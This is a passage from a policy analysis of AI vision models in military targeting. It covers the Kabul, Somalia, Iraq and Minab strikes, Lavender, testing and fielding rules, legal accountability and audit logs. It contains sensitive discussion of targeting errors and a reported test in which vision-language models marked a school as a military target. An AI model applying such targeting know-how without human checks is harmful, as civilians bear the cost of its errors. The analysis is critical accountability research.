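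Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war. He also found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the strike, though easy to miss.

The watchers correctly identified the white Toyota in the imagery but mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. Identification without a vision model can therefore also kill civilians. The fair comparison for a detector's error rate is the error rate of people judging the same scenes without it, since no military has met the standard of a perfect analyst.

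The Kabul strike is equally weak evidence that a model would have done better. A detector would also have labelled the car correctly, but its box would not have shown what the driver intended. It might have helped reveal the child, if it could find small, partly hidden people in a walled courtyard and someone was watching for those boxes.

### Somalia after December 2017

A model can make each identification more reliable and still increase the number of mistakes. If it halves the error rate but triples the number of decisions, errors rise by half. An investigation published in November 2026 by The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, tried to find out what happened in Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017, at an airbase that housed American special forces, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which takes the date from Manson. Bot Mutiny's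 *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The third row below is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike. In the last row, one in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and slightly more than one in five of 153 is 31 or 32. If strikes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time, so the row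 is weak evidence of a change.

The main confounder is a change in the rules. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the near-certainty standard for strikes there. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Looser rules and software that finds more targets would both lead to more strikes, so the totals can't be used to separate their effects. The "before" period also includes about eight months under the new rules.

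According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. A change of collector partway through the "after" period could affect how many deaths were recorded. The same page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents with fair evidence or American confirmation. The minimums in the November analysis total 104 for just four years, which is more than the page's minimum for the whole period, so that analysis presumably includes less certain reports or newer records.

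In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, while Airwars thought the number might be up to 6,800 per cent higher (The Intercept, 2020). The two were a woman and a child killed in a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018, about four months after Maven arrived, though it is unknown whether Maven had any part in the strike. The command first announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and corrected this a year later (The Intercept, 2019). The Pentagon's investigation, published by The Intercept (2023), found that the strike had followed standard procedures. If so, the procedures may have been at fault.

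Researchers would need to know which strikes began with one of the model's detections to isolate its effect, and the military classifies even the number of strikes that Maven aided. The software's presence at the base does not show that it was used, because special operators there at first disconnected it. Manson's accuracy figures for early models in unfamiliar places, sometimes below 10 per cent, may not apply here, because developers first trained Maven on thousands of hours of video from Somalia.

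Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is sound, but the data also don't show that AI increased harm. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no error rate in the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes. The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon.

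Officials have linked Maven to individual strikes at least once. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify where there might be threats. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian death, and Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command later said it "did not know" about the official's claim about AI, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Unless the command records which targets computer vision first detected, even its own staff can't calculate how often those detections led to mistakes.

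### Minab, Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Many reports call it a girls' school, although the prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead pupils.

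The best-supported cause is an old database record that still listed the school as part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Newer information was available. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website and had posted dozens of photographs of its pupils. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The images were therefore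 clear enough to show the changes, and at least one person had interpreted them correctly.

Maven's role is harder to establish. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System. Staff had entered the school in Maven with the other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it is unclear why. The public accounts don't describe a vision model labelling the building as military, so staff seem to have relied too much on the platform's handling of records.

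Palantir denies being responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was to blame. After the strike, it added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. This suggests such checks were technically possible, though nobody has published how many bad records the tools miss.

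CNN's reporting appears to contradict the claim that staff were waiting for a warning. Three sources told the network that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different system from Maven, or if they flagged old records but not records that newer images contradicted. If staff saw an alert and dismissed it, they made an error of judgement on top of the earlier database error.

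The staff had little time, because the administration wanted an overwhelming first assault and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said that work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes in Maven. In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, Palantir's chief technology officer said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran campaign one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got about five minutes. The claim promotes his product, but at that pace nobody could have examined a site's history in detail.

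The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams provided another check, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and officials don't know whether one would have caught the mistake.

Al Jazeera found that the school had been clearly separate from the base for at least ten years and asked whether the attack was deliberate. The separation is good evidence that the attackers could have known about the school, but not that they did. In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The State Department said it did not consider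 the report credible.

The Pentagon had not released its own report by mid-October, and advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials described the report as nearly complete, but the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still under way. It is therefore still unclear whether Maven displayed any warning about the school, whether a vision model ever examined the building, and who saw the old record and approved it. On the evidence so far, the error began in the database, and people then missed or ignored several chances to correct it. The available accounts do not show that Maven's software malfunctioned.

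### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system, often cited in debates about AI targeting, is not a vision model. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that it rates people in Gaza by how closely data about them, such as their communications, resemble data about known militants. According to the magazine's sources, Lavender flagged up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly checking that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

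Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent came from a manual check of several hundred people it had marked. The rate estimates the share of marked people who were not militants, so it corresponds to a precision of 90 per cent. It can't be compared with Maven's figures for recognising objects, and it doesn't show how many militants Lavender missed. If the sample was 300 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people among 37,000. Some of the errors reportedly involved people who had the same name as a militant or a phone that had once belonged to one, and sharper images would not have corrected the data behind those errors.

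### What a test could have revealed

The detector at Barisha was right about the vehicle, so a test of the model alone would have revealed no problem, but a trial of the human-machine team could have revealed one. Testers could show commanders recorded video of vehicles near past raids, with and without the detector's boxes, using only vehicles whose occupants investigators later identified. If the commanders chose to attack 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles without boxes and 15 per cent of the same vehicles with them, the boxes would be influencing decisions about the occupants despite containing no information about them.

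For Kabul, testers could run a trial without any model by showing analysts several hours of video of an innocent driver and telling only half of them to expect a car bomb. If 40 per cent of that half called the driver a threat and only 10 per cent of the others did, the warning would account for most of the mistakes. Testers could also give a third group a detector and measure whether its "person" boxes made analysts more likely to notice a child before a strike.

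In Somalia, the military could have separated the detector's effect from that of looser rules by randomly choosing which drone flights used the detector, but the 217 strikes in the analysis are too few for such a comparison. Researchers would need about 610 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 20 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians. A trial on recorded video could provide enough decisions without real strikes. Logs of which detections led to strikes would still help investigators trace individual errors to the model, the analyst or the rules.

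A useful test of Lavender would have had independent analysts assess a random sample of the people it marked, along with some it didn't, without seeing its ratings. Testers could then have measured how many of the wrong ratings a 20-second review caught. If reviewers checked only whether the target was male, they would have caught women marked by mistake but not civilian men.

At Minab, the most useful test would have been an audit of the target list. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records described buildings whose use had changed. A random sample of 300 would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and finding one would warn the commander about the whole list, but the sample would have only a 30 per cent chance of including the school. Checking all 1,000 records at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 28 analysts. Searching for records that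 nobody had verified in recent years would take far less time and could show which ones to check first. In an earlier exercise, testers could also have planted old records in Maven and asked staff which ones the software would flag, to find out whether they expected a check that it did not perform.

Current images might not have been enough if another model had checked the target. Vals AI, a research institute, showed general-purpose vision-language models recent satellite images of Minab, one with children visible in a playground, and asked them to mark military targets. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of ordinary runs, and results differed considerably between developers. The models tested are not Maven's detectors, and Vals AI cautions that the study doesn't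 measure accuracy in real combat. A military testing a model for this job would need images of many schools, clinics and homes beside bases, some of them former military buildings, and would have to count how often the model marked each as a target.

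## Who approves fielding and who answers for an error

Testing can prevent a faulty detector from being fielded only if someone must read the results and can refuse the model. In the United States, several offices share this work, but no public rule requires any of them to reject a targeting model for making too many errors. If an error leads to a wrongful strike, the state may be responsible under international law, but the people involved rarely face criminal charges if they honestly believed the target was military.

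### Program managers and test offices

A program manager buys the system, plans its tests and recommends fielding to a more senior acquisition official. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads the Pentagon's independent test office. The director approves operational test plans for programs on an oversight list and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress, and can report that a system doesn't work but can't forbid its use. For the largest weapon programs, full-rate production can't legally begin until the director has reported, but the report doesn't have to be favourable.

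That rule suits aircraft and missiles, which leave a factory in batches, but not a platform that gets a new software version every 90 days and has no production run to hold back. Many newer programs also use a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, which is outside the test office's formal mandate. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programs, according to Military Times. Test office staff warned auditors that the armed services could choose the fast track to avoid tests the law would otherwise require.

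Software also needs an authority to operate, which certifies that it is secure enough for a government network. War on the Rocks reports that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. The review is an obstacle to fielding, but it covers security and not accuracy, so a detector that labels every fuel tanker as a launcher can pass.

The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, has the main responsibility for AI policy. It issues guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. The services and agencies reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The head of the CDAO answered directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, but now answers to the under secretary for research and engineering. A release carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports Maven. This office may be the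 CDAO under a new name.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has its own policy of reviewing weapons before it buys them. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military objective.

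Reviewers can judge a bomb by how far it tends to land from its aim point, but a detector's reliability depends much more on where the military uses it. In the earlier launcher example, the same detector's precision fell from 98 per cent on a balanced test set to 31 per cent in a district with few launchers. A commander would learn little from an approval that did not name the conditions of use. A more useful approval would cover, for example, daylight imagery of open country, with an analyst checking each box against an earlier image.

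It is unsettled whether a decision aid needs an Article 36 review at all. A detector that only marks objects on a map does not fire anything, so a state can argue that it is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. The opposing argument is that software that helps forces decide what to attack is part of their method of warfare. The second reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, since a poor detector can cause an accurate missile to hit the wrong truck.

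Retraining raises a similar problem, because American policy covers modifications to weapons as well as new ones, but a full legal review of every new model version would be impractical. Lawyers could instead set limits in advance. For example, a new version might need another review if it marked more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as launchers, or if the military wanted to use it with a different sensor.

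The Pentagon is trying to shorten such reviews, as in a recent memo on weapons that shoot down drones. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the department's release, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information and share them. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who deny a request must record their reasons and send them to a central task force, but the release mentions no such duty for officials who approve one. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the defense secretary had reissued the memo by 10 November.

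The memo doesn't apply to Maven, but its reasoning could easily spread to other systems because the department tells approvers to treat delay as an operational risk. Treating delay that way is clearly right for a base under drone attack. Sharing reviews also saves time when the systems are the same, but a detector that separates drones from birds in a desert may do worse on a coast full of gulls, even with the same software.

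### Directive 3000.09 and decision aids

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but to develop one, a program must pass a review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the policy. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added a flowchart of the decisions and a working group to help programs through them, but no major new limits.

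Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. The same detector can therefore face very different scrutiny depending on the system it is attached to.

| Where the detector runs | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| On a map in a headquarters | Staff and commander | Not required, because the software is arguably not part of a weapon |
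| In an armed drone that marks vehicles for its operator | Operator | Normally exempt as semi-autonomous, though the directive's design and test rules apply |
| In a missile that searches for launchers and attacks them | The missile | Required before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption or waiver applies |

The detector makes the same mistakes in all three cases, but the directive requires less in the first two because a person can correct them. That is reasonable if the person has time and independent evidence. It is much less reasonable if a targeter clicks "accept, accept, accept", because the rules still treat that person as having selected the target.

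CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still read the definition as covering drones and missiles, although the software that assigns targets to them matters more. It proposes covering any software agent capable of selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention. This would extend the definition to future systems that direct weapons by themselves, but probably not to Maven as the Pentagon describes it, since people still approve the targets. The directive would need a different criterion to cover decision aids, such as whether a model's output can place an object on a target list.

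A revision of the directive is overdue. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as pending and urged the Pentagon to tighten its definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November, although it may have an unreleased one. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's vote alone does not make them law.

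International rules are unlikely to fill the gap soon. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Washington Post, reports that the two countries' delegations removed several safeguards from a United Nations draft, including requirements that a person verify any AI-selected target before a strike and that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably". Without the first requirement, human verification depends on the general law of war and each military's own orders.

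### The geospatial agency, Britain and Sweden

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency comes closest to licensing vision models themselves. In 2024 it began a pilot to accredit models that analyse imagery, using a standard evaluation framework. Accreditation has an advantage over the other checks because it applies to the model whether or not anyone calls the system a weapon. The agency does not appear to have published its pass marks or a list of models that failed. The Pentagon moved Maven's oversight out of the agency in March 2026, so it is unclear whether new Maven models still go through the process.

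Britain is a party to the Protocol and reviews new weapons under Article 36. In 2024 its Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, an internal directive on dependable AI that covers systems across the ministry, including decision aids and others that aren't weapons. Each main part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and the riskiest projects go to more senior levels for approval. These officers published a joint report, *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025). Investigators can question a named officer after a failure, but that officer belongs to the same organisation that wants the system.

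Sweden uses a standing committee that the government set up in the 1970s. Military agencies must notify it of projects to study, develop, buy or modify weapons or methods of combat. Its members include officers and specialists in law, medicine and weapons technology. If a project would conflict with international law, the committee urges the agency to redesign it, find an alternative or restrict its use. Because the notification rule covers modifications and methods, it is easier to bring a retrained detector before the committee, but someone still has to decide that the change is large enough to report.

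None of these three systems has a published maximum error rate for a targeting model. They differ mainly in how easily a decision aid can go unreviewed, and the British directive is clearer on this than the American one.

### Oversight after the 2025 cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office to eliminate functions that the law didn't require or that duplicated others. He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Military Times reports that his memo projected savings of $300 million a year and a more efficient force. Posts had risen to 45 by September 2025.

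GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined the results. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Dividing programs by posts gives about two programs per post before the cuts, six with 30 posts and four with 45. These ratios are rough because some posts are administrative. A table in the report lists only 89 posts for May 2025, possibly because it leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished. Even if the office started with 89 posts, the cut to 30 removed two thirds of them.

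Some of the 92 programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing, cancellation or a merger, so not all of them lost necessary oversight. Better evidence of damage comes from the remaining staff, who told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Work on a support contract also stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office lost secure workspace too, which matters for targeting models because most of their results are probably classified.

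The cuts also removed most of the office's senior civilians. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that these officials had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs. A junior tester may find the same fault as a senior official but have more trouble persuading a general to delay fielding. GAO concluded that the risk of undocumented shortfalls had increased, but it did not identify a fielded system with one. The public accounts don't show whether Maven is among the 173 programs.

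The office for responsible AI is smaller still. In February 2026 the CDAO had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times. A council meant to settle problems between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials cited other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, and said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council a charter.

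These gaps may extend to individual projects. Four of the 10 officials GAO surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in a story carried by KJZZ that the principles come from a memo and aren't a binding instruction. Six of the 10 had identified risks in operational use, but a team that looks for risks should find some, so this isn't a sign of bad practice.

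The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that aren't in statute. The manual on operational tests of AI is department policy, so the board could presumably waive the manual's requirement for a held-back test set. There is no public evidence that it has done so. War on the Rocks says the removal of many barriers is long overdue but argues that the department lacks the staff, computers and independent benchmarks to evaluate what it now fields faster. It also criticises the June memorandum for not specifying which office is responsible for assurance. The White House ordered the defense secretary, the head of the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, but testing every model with those methods would take much more work than writing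 them.

Waiving a test can be sensible, for instance when an identical model has just passed the same test elsewhere. The waiver should still be in writing, with the reason, an expiry date and the name of the person who accepted the risk. Otherwise, a commander who receives the model cannot tell whether it passed the test or the test was never run.

Hegseth defended the general approach when he announced an overhaul of weapon buying in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Shelby Pierson, the former geospatial-agency official, argues more specifically that slow adoption is itself a danger. Opponents modify their vehicles, so a model that waits a year for approval may be out of date by the time it is fielded. If the current version finds 70 of every 100 launchers and the new one finds 90, then during each month of delay the current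 version misses 20 more launchers in every 100 than the new one would, and some of them may fire.

Pierson makes a strong case against queues, repeated paperwork and secrecy rules that keep images from developers, but a weaker one against testing. Without a test, nobody knows that the new version finds 90, and it might also mistake twice as many fuel tankers for launchers. Running stored scenes through both versions could reveal this within days, so a program short of time should reduce waiting before it cuts testing.

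### Removing test reports from public view

On 30 July 2026 the test office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on weapon programs. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The department also said defence partners could still use the reports.

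Combining facts in this way is a real risk. One report might mention that a detector struggles in snow, and another that a unit in Alaska has received it. But the department removed whole reports from public view and did not publish versions without the sensitive details. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that hiding malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed to a 1983 law that requires unclassified annual reports and a 2011 law that requires the Pentagon to post unclassified reports to Congress online. He saw no way around these laws without involving Congress.

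The reports mostly covered large programs such as the F-35 fighter, so removing them probably hid few error rates for detectors. The precedent matters more, because if the test office later evaluates a targeting model and writes an unclassified summary, independent researchers and the families of people killed in a strike may be unable to read it.

### The state, the commander, the operator and the developer

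Under international law, the first responsibility falls on the state. The 1907 Hague Convention, which binds the United States, makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". This holds even if the forces used a commercial detector. The state may still deny a violation by arguing that its forces made a reasonable mistake, and victims' families usually can't take the state to an international court themselves. States sometimes pay without admitting liability.

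The clearest precedent predates modern vision models. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the computerised Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew mistook it for a fighter descending towards the ship, although the system's data showed it climbing. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families but did not admit legal liability. When relatives sued the government and companies that built Aegis, an American appeal court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat.

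A commander is responsible for their own decision to attack and for how they supervise their staff. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can also be guilty of a subordinate's crime if they knew or had reason to know about it and failed to prevent or punish it. This doctrine works poorly for machine errors because a detector can't commit a crime, and an analyst who made an honest mistake may not have committed one either. The commander can still face discipline for setting a pace at which nobody could check the targets, or for using a model outside its approved conditions.

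The operator answers for what they could see and do. An analyst who ignored a mandatory check may be punished for dereliction of duty, but one who followed every procedure and was misled by the display probably should not be. The last person who clicked is easy to blame because the log contains their name. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

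Developers are the hardest to hold accountable. Besides the bar on claims arising from combat, American courts often protect a contractor that followed a design the government approved and disclosed the dangers it knew of. The government can still enforce its contract, and a supplier that knowingly lied about test results to get paid could face a fraud case. Precise requirements therefore improve accountability as well as testing, because a supplier can truthfully claim to have met a vague requirement by using a convenient test set.

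The June memorandum's accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads accountable for duties concerning free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It doesn't mention mistaken strikes. Within the government, the memorandum is still often read as placing accountability with commanders. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, assess it as part of an approach that relies on the military chain of command rather than outside regulators.

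### Honest mistakes and recklessness

Criminal law usually requires more than a wrongful result. The statute of the International Criminal Court punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it removes the required intent or knowledge. A person could make such a mistake by approving an attack on a farm truck that a detector labeled "launcher". Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without justification.

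| What the person knew or did | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Compared an earlier image and still believed it was a launcher | No crime, if the belief was honest |
| Had time to check but assumed the detector was right | Negligence, which may lead to discipline or lesser charges in a national court |
| Knew that most such boxes were wrong and approved it without looking | Recklessness, which is enough for a war crime in some courts but probably not at the International Criminal Court |
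| Recognised a farm truck and approved it anyway | Intent, and therefore a war crime |

The first two rows cover most known cases. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the American military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators found that the crew had not known the building was a hospital.

Test results can move a case from one row to another. An analyst who has seen only the 98 per cent precision from the balanced test set has little reason to doubt a box, while one who has seen the district's figure of 31 per cent knows that most boxes are wrong. If both approve the same box after an equally brief glance, the second is much closer to recklessness. This gives a military an incentive not to measure the district's error rate, because its staff then have a better defence. The duty to do everything feasible to verify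 a target should count against that choice, since measuring a detector's errors before relying on it is usually feasible.

Knowing an overall error rate is different from knowing that a particular target is civilian. A commander who approves 1,000 targets, each with 99 per cent certainty, expects about 10 mistakes but doesn't know which ones they are. Prosecutors would find it hard to use that expectation to prove that the commander intended to attack civilians. The expectation may still be evidence that the commander should have ordered more checks, especially if each check took only a few minutes.

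### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that learning machines can cause deaths for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict its behaviour, and that learning from data weakens both conditions. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons. The programmer may have warned the military that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, the commander can't control which targets it chooses, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

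Unlike in Sparrow's case, a person approves the attack when a detector only marks objects on a map. Even so, an error can leave no one to hold responsible if responsibility is divided among enough people. If an attack kills a truck driver by mistake, the supplier may have disclosed the error rate, the program manager may have run every required test, the analyst may have worked at the ordered pace and the commander may have relied on the analyst. Each could then show that they acted reasonably.

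One reply is that the commander chose to rely on an imperfect tool and is responsible for that choice, just as a commander is responsible for using artillery that sometimes lands off target. The comparison works if the commander knows how often the detector fails in local conditions. Artillery crews have tables of how widely their shells scatter, but staff who use Maven may have only the score on the screen.

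Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed in 2016 that society should set a tolerable failure rate, as it does for bridges. If a system stays within that limit, the remaining deaths are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. If it exceeds the limit, investigators can ask whether the engineers, the testers or the users were at fault. The proposal makes testing central to responsibility. But people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas a farmer under a foreign drone gains nothing from the drone and had no part in setting the limit. The military would have to disclose its limit, at least to a court or a legislature, and no military appears to have done so for a targeting model.

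The law professor Rebecca Crootof has argued that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty. This would help victims and give states a financial reason to reduce errors, but it would not satisfy people who want a named official to explain the decision.

Human Rights Watch (2023) considers Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to concerns about accountability and other issues. For decision aids, most of the accountability gap comes from how organisations divide the work and what they tell each other, so it is easier to narrow than the gap Sparrow describes. A military could name one person who accepts the measured error rate for each area of use and another who sets the pace of review. Assigning responsibility to the operator is mostly a formality if people don't understand the system's operating limits. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University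 told Military Times that meaningful human control requires them to gain this understanding through development, testing and training.

### The records an investigator needs

Naming responsible people helps only if investigators can reconstruct what those people knew. The records below would let investigators tell whether an error came from the model, the data, the display or the decision.

| Record | What it settles |
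|---|---|
| Model version, threshold and settings | Whether the fielded model was the one that testers evaluated |
| Image as the model received it | Whether the necessary detail was there or compression had removed it |
| Label and confidence score | Whether the model or a person named the object wrongly |
| What the screen displayed | Whether the analyst could see the score, the age of the image and any warnings |
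| Operator's actions and their times | Whether anyone opened another image, changed the label or dismissed an alert |
| Target file and the source of each item | Whether separate confirmations came from the same detection or an old record |
| Test history, approvals and waivers | What error rate the military knew about, and who accepted it |

If a strike hits a farm truck recorded as a launcher in the file, investigators can run the archived model on the saved image. If it again returns "launcher, 0.83", the model made the error, and the test history shows whether anyone knew that it confused such trucks with launchers. If it returns "truck", someone or something changed the label later, and investigators can look for the change in the action log. If it returns "launcher" on the saved image but "truck" on the drone's original recording, the compressed video that reached the headquarters probably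 caused the error.

To be able to rerun the model, the military has to archive the model itself, the software that prepares its images and details of the hardware. A version number is not enough, because developers may have replaced the model twice by the time an investigation is six months old. The log can show that an analyst had an earlier image open for 40 seconds, but not whether they looked at the truck or what they concluded. Investigators still need to interview people, preferably before those people learn what the log contains.

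Storage is not a serious obstacle. At 1,000 targets a day, keeping 20 five-megabyte images for each would take 100 gigabytes a day, which fits on a memory card. Continuous video and screen recordings take more space, but a military could keep them all for a fixed period and then only those linked to a strike or a complaint. It should also keep a random sample of detections that led to no strike, since investigators can't tell whether a pattern of clicks was unusual without knowing what was normal.

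The Pentagon already requires some of these records in other rules. Its manual covers test records, and a separate instruction that took effect in September 2026 covers programs that use AI to write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that these programs must record the models, versions and significant data sets used to generate or test the software. No public rule appears to require all the records in the table for detections that contribute to a strike.

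A headquarters that may have made a mistake shouldn't be able to edit or delete the evidence of it. The system could send each day's log to an inspector outside the chain of command, along with a hash that would reveal later changes. These logs could also clear people, such as an analyst who flagged the truck as doubtful before someone else approved it.
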